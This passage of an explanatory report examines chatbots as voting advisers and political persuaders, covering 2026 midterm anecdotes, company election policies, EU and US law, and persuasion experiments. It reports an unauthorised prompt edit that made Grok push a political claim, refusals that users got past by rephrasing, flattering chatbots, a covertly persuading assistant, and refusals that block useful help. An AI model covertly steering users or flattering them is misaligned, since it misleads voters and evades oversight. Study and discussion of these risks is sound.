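The errors resemble Gemini's in Germany. The chatbots usually identified the correct side of the political spectrum, then chose the most prominent party on that side. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said one party on each side had "sucked up all the votes" in its corner. But party size doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party, surprisingly often.

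### Voters in the 2026 midterms

American ballots can be very long, and voters often know nothing about many of the candidates. Requests for voting advice made up a tiny share of chatbot use in the autumn of 2026, but some people who asked for it have described what happened.

Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her primary ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, according to a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Claude at first declined. Taylor then asked for links to respected progressive groups and for help with a strategy to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two in the mayoral race. Claude described each contest, linked to voter guides, and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Neither the Wahl-O-Mat nor the distance formula could have given that advice, because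 it depended on how other people were likely to vote.

ChatGPT likewise resisted when a libertarian in Atlanta asked which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian. When he told it to go by the candidates' voting records, it suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. The voter told The New York Times that he felt "a bit lazy" and wasn't sure that everything was correct.

Other voters were more enthusiastic. Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, filled out his whole ballot with Claude's help in under half an hour and called it his most informed vote ever. Rikki Powers of Baltimore cut his research from about 20 hours to one, and checked some of the links before voting. In these accounts, the chatbots saved time and made people feel confident, but nobody compared the advice with a well-researched alternative, so it is unclear whether the choices suited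 them.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it gave him the record of the incumbent senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It had found less on her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and avoided filling the gap with standard Democratic positions. This was careful, but it left him with much more material about one candidate than the other. Yamil Velez, who led the basic income experiment, told The New York Times that these tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media.

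Johnson described ChatGPT as "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces someone's existing leanings, leaving them more confident without having learned much. David Rand, who used AI to choose between school board candidates, also warned that it tends to mirror users' biases. This is hard to separate from good advice, because a recommendation is supposed to reflect the voter's values. It becomes a fault when the chatbot changes how it describes the candidates to suit the person asking. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers were studying how answers vary between users during the midterms, but thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias.

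NPR also ran its own test shortly before the election. Its reporters pressed five chatbots to name candidates, and four of the chatbots produced lists. OpenAI objected that NPR had designed the experiment to get a particular response. The company has a point, because a reporter's repeated pressing doesn't show what happens when most people ask. But Taylor and the voter in Atlanta weren't testing anything, and both got a name by rephrasing a request the chatbot had first refused.

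### Should chatbots refuse?

The Dutch authority wants AI companies to stop their chatbots from giving any voting advice. Van der Burgt compared requests for such advice to requests for help with making weapons, which chatbots already refuse. His main argument is that nobody outside the companies can find out why a chatbot names one party rather than another.

Skewed advice from a chatbot is more serious than skewed advice from a friend because many people might receive the same advice. A friend with bad judgement affects only a few votes, and other people's friends will err in other directions. If one German voter in 20 followed Gemini's recommendation, and these voters resembled the survey sample, the AfD's share of the national vote would be about half a percentage point higher (10 points × 0.05) than if the same people had followed the formula.

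Voters in Germany or the Netherlands lose little when a chatbot refuses to answer, because it can send them to a tested public tool. Someone with a ballot full of unfamiliar judges and school board candidates loses more. Velez asks what the alternative is, since few voters will spend hours researching local races at the county clerk's office. Without help, they may skip those contests or choose a name they recognise. If the German results hold for real users, people with little interest in politics would also lose the most from a ban.

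Refusals that users can get around by rephrasing the question may be the worst arrangement, because they stop people who accept the first answer but still give persistent users a flawed recommendation. Stricter refusals could also block useful help. Before his long session, Johnson had once raised politics with ChatGPT and got only a short reply that it couldn't help.

Zhu suggests asking chatbots about the parties rather than for recommendations. Anthropic's stated policy is similarly that Claude should help people reach their own conclusions. The evidence so far supports this approach, because chatbots seem better at explaining a policy than at choosing between parties. A chatbot could set out each candidate's position on the issues the voter names, cite sources, clearly mark any gaps, and leave the weighing to the voter or a published formula.

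The division between informing voters and recommending a candidate is hard to enforce. A voter who asks for a table of candidates on three issues and picks the one with the most ticks has in effect received a recommendation, because the chatbot chose which votes and statements to include. The voter may also never have considered a fourth issue.

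## What could each use do to democracy, for good or ill?

Chatbots that explain politics could help people cast votes that match what they want. They could also pass the same mistakes to millions of voters at once, and whoever runs the chatbots could use them to campaign. Some of these dangers have appeared in experiments or real events, while others would arise only if small effects grew over time.

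In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) pair each danger with an opportunity and recommend neither optimism nor despair. For example, the technology that could spread falsehoods could also help people check facts.

### A tutor for people who rarely follow politics

The main hope for using chatbots to educate voters is that they will make explanations cheap. Oregon's citizens' panel needed about two dozen people and five days to study one ballot measure, while a chatbot conversation can cost a few cents to run. A voter can ask what a bond is, ask for a simpler explanation, and then ask for a Vietnamese translation for her mother, without feeling embarrassed or wearing anyone out.

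Summerfield and colleagues expect AI to help voters learn about the issues that concern them most, find out which parties represent their interests, and understand their rights. Better information might also correct voters' false beliefs about the other party's supporters. The researchers report that US Republicans think 32% of Democrats are LGBTQ, when the true figure is 6%, and that Democrats think 38% of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year, when it is 2%. A chatbot could give the correct figures to anyone who asked, but models tend to caricature groups unless carefully instructed.

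Experiments support part of this hope by showing that people learn from chatbots. The benefit to democracy also depends on who uses them. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. That is roughly one adult in five, and the information could be about any subject, not only politics.

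People who already follow politics are probably more likely to ask chatbots about it, so chatbots could widen the gap in political knowledge even if each conversation teaches uninterested people more. Suppose a conversation adds 8 points to an uninterested person's score on a 100-point quiz, but only 4 points to a keen follower's. If 5% of uninterested people and 30% of keen followers have such a conversation, the average score rises by 0.4 points in the first group and 1.2 in the second.

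It isn't clear who gains more from a conversation with a chatbot. In Furniturewala and colleagues' study, people who already felt able to understand politics gained more, while Gemini's voting advice offered the most to Germans with the least interest in politics. Chatbots also answered questions about voting worse in Spanish than in English.

### The same answer for everyone

Someone who searches the web for a tax proposal may see links to newspapers, campaigns and government offices, and notice that they disagree. A chatbot usually gives one well-written answer, which may not mention the disagreement. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which proposes research on chatbots with several voices, argues that chatbots with a single persona tend to erode critical thinking.

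The comparison makes the old habits look better than they are, because many people never read past the first link, and many others get most of their news from one television channel. In the British survey, far more voters used television than chatbots to find out about politics. A chatbot can also set out several opposing views on request, which a television bulletin can't do.

A slant would matter more if millions of people got it from the same few models. Summerfield and colleagues warn that even weak biases could significantly change the distribution of political beliefs. Competition between companies might not balance out the slants, as it may with left-wing and right-wing newspapers, because all 41 models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested leaned the same way on a questionnaire. Still, there is much better evidence of a slant on questionnaires than of an effect on elections. In experiments,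 default chatbots have moved opinions only slightly, or not detectably.

Another fear is that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate a reply higher when it agrees with them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites evidence that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do when judging the same situation, and that users trust these chatbots more.

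The fear that flattery will polarise voters conflicts with the fear that chatbots will pull everybody to the left, because a chatbot that agrees with everybody can't also do that. Hewitt and colleagues found that discussing policy with a chatbot caused almost no change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which should have widened if flattery made people more extreme. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that chatbots might even be better for public debate than social media, where algorithms often promote the most divisive posts. The idea that flattery will polarise voters is still mostly a guess, although there is good evidence that chatbots flatter people.

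### Handing over the decision

A voter might also stop weighing the arguments herself. Philosophers use the term *epistemic authority* for a source that someone trusts to know better than they do. Under a view called *preemptionism*, an authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons rather than add to them.

Suppose a voter remembers the fire station flooding twice, and a chatbot tells her that the station's flood risk is low. *Epistemic Deference to AI*, by the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025), defends a "total evidence" view, under which she should treat the chatbot's answer as one more reason and weigh it against what she saw. She might then ask where the estimate came from and discover that it predates the floods. A preemptionist who considered the chatbot an authority would tell her to set her memory aside.

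Preemptionism is the view that people should let an authority's judgment replace their own reasoning instead of weighing it with other evidence. Lange thinks the usual objections to this view are stronger for AI because its workings are opaque, its authority reinforces itself, and it gives few signs when it fails. A human adviser who doesn't know a subject well may hesitate, while a chatbot can give a wrong election deadline as fluently as a right one. Continuing to weigh evidence also helps people maintain their skill at it.

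Voters have long relied on parties, unions, newspapers and better-informed friends, and nobody can check every claim on a long ballot. Relying on others makes more sense for some questions than for others. A voter can safely accept the official date of an election without being given reasons, but no expert can tell her whether a safer fire station is worth $110 a year to her, because that depends on what she values.

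*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that voters should not defer to AI even if it is wiser than they are, because legitimate authority depends on people authorising it conditionally and as relative equals. Voters can remove a politician who fails them, but they might feel unqualified to resist a supposedly superintelligent machine. They would also stop seeing themselves as people whose own claims count. This is a strong argument against letting AI make binding decisions, but a weaker one against advice that a voter can ignore or compare with a second chatbot's.

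*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who outsource their opinions to AI may develop less coherent preferences and get worse at reasoning for themselves. Some voters ask chatbots to decide for them, but a lasting loss of political judgement is an extrapolation. Such a loss would probably take years to appear, and even the unusually long basic income experiment tested covert persuasion for only eight weeks.

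### Grok and "white genocide"

The fear that someone inside a company could turn an information tool into an advocate has already come true. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up the claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a user who asked about a baseball player's salary got an explanation of the claim and of an anti-apartheid song.

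Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got a similar reply. She told the Associated Press that someone seemed to have hard-coded the response (*Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with South Africa's racial politics?*, The Star, 2025). Chatbots' replies usually vary a lot, but these made nearly the same points each time. Musk has often repeated the allegation of genocide, which the South African government strongly denies.

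xAI gave its explanation late the next day. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said that this broke its policies and had bypassed its review process, but didn't name the person responsible. Grok had by then offered its own explanation. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, report that it blamed an instruction from xAI. This fits the company's account, but it is weak evidence by itself because chatbots often invent explanations for their behaviour.

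In February 2025, users found another such change, a prompt that had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok began using that name in July, after more changes to its instructions.

The May episode shows that a small prompt change can quickly make a widely used information tool serve one side without its users' consent. It doesn't show that Grok persuaded anyone. The replies were so irrelevant that people noticed at once, and many probably trusted Grok less afterwards. Platformer predicts that later interventions will be subtler and more relevant. Subtlety would make them harder to notice, but it also seems to have made a chatbot much less persuasive in the basic income experiment.

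Writing about AI persuasion, Vargiu and Nai ask, "who controls this capacity?" In a commercial chatbot, its owner does, or any employee who can edit the prompt. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) likewise argues that the problem is the priorities of the companies that own AI platforms, not the technology itself.

Newspaper owners have also used their papers to promote their politics, and democracies have survived. Readers could switch papers, just as chatbot users can switch companies. But anyone can buy a newspaper and criticise what it prints, while chatbot conversations are private and can differ from one user to the next. People also come to a chatbot for help with other things and may not expect a political message.

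People outside the company can also exploit an information tool. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its falsehoods. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, links the video to Russia. The article argues that chatbots can give such claims more credibility than any social media post. That seems plausible, but the episode doesn't show how many voters believed the falsehoods.

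### Cheap influence and who can afford it

Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, warns of political persuasion "at an industrial scale", in which campaigns shape attitudes by producing large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information. With AI, they no longer need detailed psychological profiles of voters or many people to write the messages.

Low prices could also make elections fairer. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that US campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online advertising in the 2024 election cycle. They argue that cheap chatbots could give poorly funded campaigns a kind of personal contact with voters that used to require large budgets and staff.

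Owning the best model doesn't seem to be much of an advantage either. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, describe a common fear that larger models will concentrate influence among a few powerful actors. Their results weaken this fear, since training made a small, freely available model as persuasive as some larger ones. But the results also mean that no company can keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it.

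Money would still matter, because campaigns have to pay to reach voters. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 per conversation through Meta's advertisements. At that price, a campaign with $1 million could buy about 270,000 conversations, and one with $100,000 about 27,000. A free model would barely change those numbers, because nearly all of the cost is advertising.

If both sides use chatbots, their effects on a voter who talks to both may largely cancel out. That is less likely if one side has far more money, or if voters talk only to the chatbot of the side they already like. False beliefs don't cancel out. If each side's chatbot tells the same voter 20 things, four of them false, she hears eight falsehoods even if her preference ends up where it started.

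Argyle thinks political decisions based on fabricated information threaten the legitimacy of democratic government, especially when one side's information is less accurate than the other's. Solid evidence shows that chatbots make many false claims when told to be as persuasive as possible, though newer models may make fewer. The experiments didn't measure loss of legitimacy, which is harder to measure than false claims.

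### When argument works too well

Democracy is supposed to depend on argument, so persuading voters by argument does not seem objectionable in itself. Vargiu and Nai find some hope in the experiments because the AI persuaded people most when it was polite and used evidence. They conclude that civility and facts still matter, "at least when they are delivered by a ...".

The experiments only partly fit Argyle's ideal, in which the better argument wins, because the chatbots could argue either side. In Massachusetts, one chatbot made people more favourable to a measure to legalise psychedelics, and another made people less favourable to it. At most one side can have the better argument overall, so some people must have moved towards the weaker one. Lawyers in a trial also argue whichever side they are given, but the jury hears both sides before it decides.

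Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, counts influence as persuasion rather than manipulation when people can inspect the reasons and reject them. But when a chatbot makes 25 factual claims in a few minutes, voters have very little time to inspect the reasons. They may be free to reject every claim but have no practical way to decide which ones to reject.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) is more critical. It accepts that outside influences can change people's views while preserving their autonomy, so that their judgements are still their own. But it argues that "digital rhetoric", which uses technology to change people's views, tends to undermine that autonomy. It proposes modelling a better kind of AI on philosophical inquiry. In the fire station example, such a chatbot might ask a voter what would change her mind, whereas a campaign's chatbot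 would give her the next argument for voting yes.

People may also be less critical of a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Geoff Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model instructed to oppose their view wrote all the replies, but only some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while the others believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew argued back less and were more persuaded. Many had described AI as unable to hold a real opinion or as having a fixed one, so they may have seen little point in trying to persuade it.

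Chen and colleagues found no such difference on immigration. Their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as a human or an AI (estimated difference 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.06). This may be because people argue harder about politics than about exercise, or because some participants did not believe that the chatbot was human. Some experimental evidence therefore supports the idea that voters lower their guard with AI, but this may not apply to political issues they care about.

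### From experiments to elections

Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention. Vargiu and Nai also point out that voters outside an experiment can avoid or ignore a chatbot and will hear many competing messages. The eight-week field experiment supports this argument, as does the long record of campaigns having small effects.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

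*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar case about the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% responded.

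The polling argument rules out only a very large effect. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Most of the money went on advertisements, which can't answer a voter's questions. If chatbots had shifted a few thousand votes in a close state, nobody could have detected it from the polls or the results.

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. The report is from 2024, when models were much weaker, but better writing wouldn't have solved the operations' main problem of having very few readers.

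The effects of relying on one assistant for years are harder to predict. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users learn to trust them and form one-sided emotional relationships with them. This is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it yet. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that even AI's present persuasive abilities are surprisingly hard to measure, and that researchers understand them much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

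Simon is more worried about trust than votes. In an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that people could lose trust in elections if they think politicians are using AI to meddle in them, even if this hardly ever happens. This is also a prediction, but if he is right, exaggerated warnings about persuasive chatbots could weaken that trust and so do some of the damage they are meant to prevent.

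## What keeps information tools apart from campaign tools?

Company policies, laws and users' caution can help keep chatbots that inform voters apart from chatbots that campaign. Most of these policies and laws target people who set out to persuade or deceive, so they do little about chatbots whose answers are slanted by accident.

### What the companies allow

Suppose the campaign for Measure 4, a fire station bond, wants a chatbot on its website that argues for a yes vote. The campaign plans to label the chatbot clearly as its own AI and to keep the chatbot's claims true. Whether the campaign may do this depends on whose model it uses.

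OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans public-facing campaign chatbots, automated outreach, and messages tailored to particular groups of voters, even if a person checks each message before it goes out. It also bans using OpenAI's models to decide which voter should get which message. Campaigns can still use ChatGPT for internal memos, research summaries, budgets, and drafts of speeches that a person will deliver. The head of the Measure 4 campaign could therefore ask ChatGPT for a speech but not for an email to voters making the same points.

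The rule partly applies the aim test, since it covers only messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It also depends on scale, which isn't one of the four tests. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, which is a reason for caution rather than a claim that such messages are wrong. The company refuses political advertisements on its platform for the 2026 election cycle.

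Anthropic used to be just as strict. Its *Updating our usage policy* describes a ban on using its products to promote any candidate, party, issue or position, or to ask for votes or donations. The company replaced this in its *Usage policy update* (2025) with narrower bans on deception, disruption and voter targeting, because users had complained that the old rule got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced another version, which took effect on 12 November, nine days after the midterms. Campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026).

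The remaining rules are mostly about deception. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans false information about candidates and voting, hidden sponsorship, fake supporters, and mass automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin. It also bans manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions, and it requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The Measure 4 chatbot could meet all these conditions, because the rules use the content and process tests and allow a partisan aim.

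Another rule covers attempts to influence what chatbots tell voters. A candidate can publish material that is easy for chatbots to use, but can't use Claude to build a network of websites falsely presented as independent sources for the same claims. Anthropic combined its rules on such networks after finding that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

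Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans misleading claims about democratic processes only if someone makes them "in order to deceive", so it combines the content and aim tests. It doesn't ban campaigning. Under Google's separate advertising rules, election advertisers must go through a verification process, name who paid, and disclose any synthetic or digitally altered content, according to *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026).

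Meta and xAI have published less. Meta's election statement doesn't mention safeguards for its own chatbot or models, according to Bernard's June 2026 comparison, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. The terms for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, do ban disinformation. xAI had no clear election policy, and Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that its chatbot would readily endorse candidates.

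| Company | Main rule on campaigning | Tests it relies on | A labelled, truthful chatbot for Measure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No mass messages or public chatbots for or against a candidate, party or measure | Aim, plus scale | Banned |
| Anthropic | No deception about facts, sponsors or AI origin; no manipulative techniques | Content and process | Apparently allowed |
| Google | No misleading claims about democratic processes made in order to deceive | Content and aim | Apparently allowed |
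| Meta (Llama) | No disinformation | Content | Apparently allowed |
| xAI | No clear election policy | None | No clear rule against it |

None of these rules depends on whether a tool changes votes. OpenAI's rule prohibits a campaign chatbot even if it changes no votes, and allows an accurate explanation even if it changes thousands.

### How well the rules hold

In April 2026, Anthropic tested two Claude models with 300 harmful election requests, such as writing misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, they scored 94% and 90%, respectively.

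Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation by themselves. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction. People can often remove the safeguards from models they download, so company policies will offer less protection as downloadable models catch up in capability.

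Usage policies govern what customers do with a model, not what its owner does. A ban on campaign chatbots wouldn't have stopped whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025. Companies can make separate promises about their own chatbots. OpenAI, for example, says ChatGPT is designed not to conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users in a particular direction. Such promises are hard to keep perfectly. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reach their own conclusions, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Claude advised a Los Angeles voter to choose a particular candidate for mayor.

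### Links to official voting information

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use data or tools from Democracy Works, a US nonprofit that compiles voting rules with state and local officials. ChatGPT and Google's AI products directly show the nonprofit's information on deadlines and polling places, along with vote counts from the Associated Press. On Claude.ai, users who ask about voting see a banner linking to the nonprofit's TurboVote site.

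These links help meet the content test, and they should reduce the outdated answers that auditors found. ChatGPT's version works across languages, so it could also help Spanish speakers, who got worse answers in the audits.

But a banner doesn't correct the answer beside it. Bernard notes that Anthropic's sample banner includes a warning that Claude's information may be out of date. In Anthropic's tests, the two models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms and answered the rest from training alone. OpenAI announced that its link to Democracy Works was live on 20 October, two weeks before Election Day and after registration had closed in many states. Three companies rely on the same nonprofit, so a mistake in its data could reach users of all their chatbots.

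### European law

One of the three main ways the EU regulates political persuasion by AI is through its AI Act. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It therefore depends on both how a system influences people and its aim or effect.

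That would be hard to prove about a political conversation. A chatbot that openly argues for Measure 4 with true claims almost certainly passes. One that poses as neutral is less certain to pass, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm. The Act's introduction mentions harm to people's health and finances, and it isn't clear that casting a different vote would count.

The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Their makers must assess risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign's logistics. OpenAI draws a similar line between messages to voters and internal work, but under the Act a campaign chatbot would be legal if its maker and the campaign met their duties.

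An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, so they won't apply to the French presidential election in the spring of 2027. It is also unclear whether they would cover a general-purpose chatbot that names a party when someone asks. The category depends on a system's intended use, and the chatbot's maker could argue that it was never intended to influence votes.

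A separate regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label and identify who paid for them. Advertisers need a person's explicit consent to use their personal data to target them online, and they can't use profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions. The regulation's definition of political advertising covers messages from political actors by any means, so it probably includes what a party's own chatbot tells voters. The regulation mainly applies the aim test, and adds disclosure so that people can judge the source.

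### American law

The United States has no comparable federal law on political conversations with AI. The best-known federal measure is President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not intentionally build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Agencies can let companies show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts and test results.

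The order covers only the models the government buys, not the ones voters use at home, although companies may find it easier to sell everybody the same model. It also lets officials decide what counts as neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models mustn't favour. A government could use the same power to make chatbots favour its own views.

Some states require disclosure. A California law that took effect in 2019 makes it illegal to mislead someone online into thinking a bot is human in order to influence their vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. The law was written for websites and apps, so it may not cover the text messages that some campaigns now let AI answer. Many other states regulate AI in elections, but mostly by restricting fabricated images, audio and video of candidates. OpenAI supports two federal bills, one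 that would restrict such fabrications in federal elections and one that would create voluntary guidelines for election offices.

A state that tried to copy OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots would probably run into the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech. OpenAI can impose the ban because private companies are free to refuse such work.

### The slant that nobody intended

Suppose an unintended quirk in a default chatbot's training makes it mention the $110 tax before the floods whenever someone asks about Measure 4. No campaign paid for or requested the answer, so neither OpenAI's ban nor the EU's advertising rules apply. The facts are true, so the answer doesn't break Anthropic's or Google's rules on deception. The EU's high-risk category covers systems intended to influence votes, and the US order concerns judgements that developers build in intentionally.

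Such a slant can still influence people. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes research at Yale by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and others, who found that asking a chatbot for historical facts can shift people's opinions even when the facts are accurate and nobody has told it to persuade. The effects were modest. Karell thinks they could build up in people who use chatbots often, though nobody has shown that they do.

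A law against unintended slant would need an official definition of a balanced answer, and the officials who wrote it would have their own interests in the result. With effects this small, such a law could easily do more harm than the slant itself. The main safeguard is therefore the companies' own even-handedness tests, in which most leading models score around 95%. These tests are mostly voluntary and would probably miss a slant like this one.

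### Warnings about persuasion

Users may be able to protect themselves if they know what to look out for. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, reports two experiments, one on housing policy (1,992 people) and one on 15 political questions (1,216 people). Before talking to a chatbot, some participants saw a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The chatbots then argued against most participants' existing views.

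The warning reduced the change in people's views by about half (48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%). This figure averages the percentage reductions on different issues. On a 0–100 scale, the average reduction was about 2.1 points, and people who saw no warning moved an average of 8.4 points. That suggests a reduction closer to a quarter, but the 8.4 is very uncertain, and the averages weight issues differently. Some of the movement may also have been ordinary drift away from extreme answers, which no warning could prevent. If so, these figures understate the share of real persuasion that the warning removed.

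In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side their chatbot would argue for. This had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. If a general warning is enough, that is useful, because voters who meet a covert persuader won't know which side it is on.

The warning had no detectable effect on people's trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points on a 0–100 scale (interval −2.4 to 0.7). But every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results don't show whether people who see a warning would also discount a fair explanation.

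### When a warning protects a false belief

The same resistance can work against accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed not to make up evidence, tried to persuade each of them to accept the consensus among academic economists.

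People who had seen no message beforehand became 1.20 points less attached to the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was 0.93 points among people who first read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the party they opposed. It was 0.86 points, 28% smaller than with no message, among people who also read about the political donations or remarks of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photo of him with a politician from that party. The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34% with no message to 22% with the strongest message.

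The people who read the strongest message wrote more and argued back more. Afterwards, they trusted AI slightly less (by 0.10 standard deviations) and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again. Politicians who want their supporters to keep believing that tax cuts pay for themselves could therefore benefit from calling chatbots biased, even if the chatbots are accurate.

A milder message had no detectable effect. It said that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and advised people not to treat them as the final word on contested issues. The margin of error allows for a reduction of about 17% at most, so this message seems to have done much less than Orchinik and Rand's warning. This may be because it described bias as accidental, while theirs raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation. The studies also differed in topic, since one was about correcting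 misconceptions and the other about changing political attitudes.

Warnings may also fail when the influence doesn't look like an argument. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* summarises experiments in which an AI assistant suggested text to participants and shifted their attitudes towards its position. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them before or after made no difference, perhaps because it is harder to resist an opinion you have just helped to write.

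An ideal warning would make people more sceptical of slanted answers without making them doubt fair ones. To test a warning, researchers would need to give it to some people using a balanced chatbot and others using a one-sided one, then measure what each group learns.

### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

Anthropic's policy and California's law both rely on telling people that they are talking to a machine. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for chatbots, unless it is already obvious that they are machines. Little evidence suggests that this knowledge weakens persuasion. It made no difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment on immigration, and it made people easier to persuade in Tomaino's experiments on everyday matters. Boissin and colleagues, whom Velez and colleagues cite, found that conversations with a model reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought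 it was human.

People still have good reason to want the label, because it prevents a form of deception and may stop a campaign from passing off one program as a thousand volunteers. But voters who only learn that "this is an AI" may assume it is neutral. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that telling voters someone may have instructed the AI to persuade them would help more. For the Measure 4 chatbot, "paid for by Yes on 4" is probably the more useful half of the label.

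### Checking chatbots from outside

People can't learn from warnings and labels whether a company has secretly changed its chatbot's instructions. Outside auditors might find out by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions, as Velez and colleagues propose.

Their own experiment shows roughly how hard this would be. The covert assistant mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations. If an auditor had 100 everyday conversations with it, each with the same 3.4% chance of a mention, the probability of at least one mention would be about 97% (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). A single mention would prove little, since an ordinary chatbot might also bring up basic income occasionally. The auditor would need enough conversations from before and after the change to show that mentions had become more common. Asking mainly about jobs and money would make this quicker.

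A company that tried to push users to the left or right in general would be easier to catch than one with a narrower agenda, because its chatbot's answers would change on many subjects and auditors would have more chances to notice.

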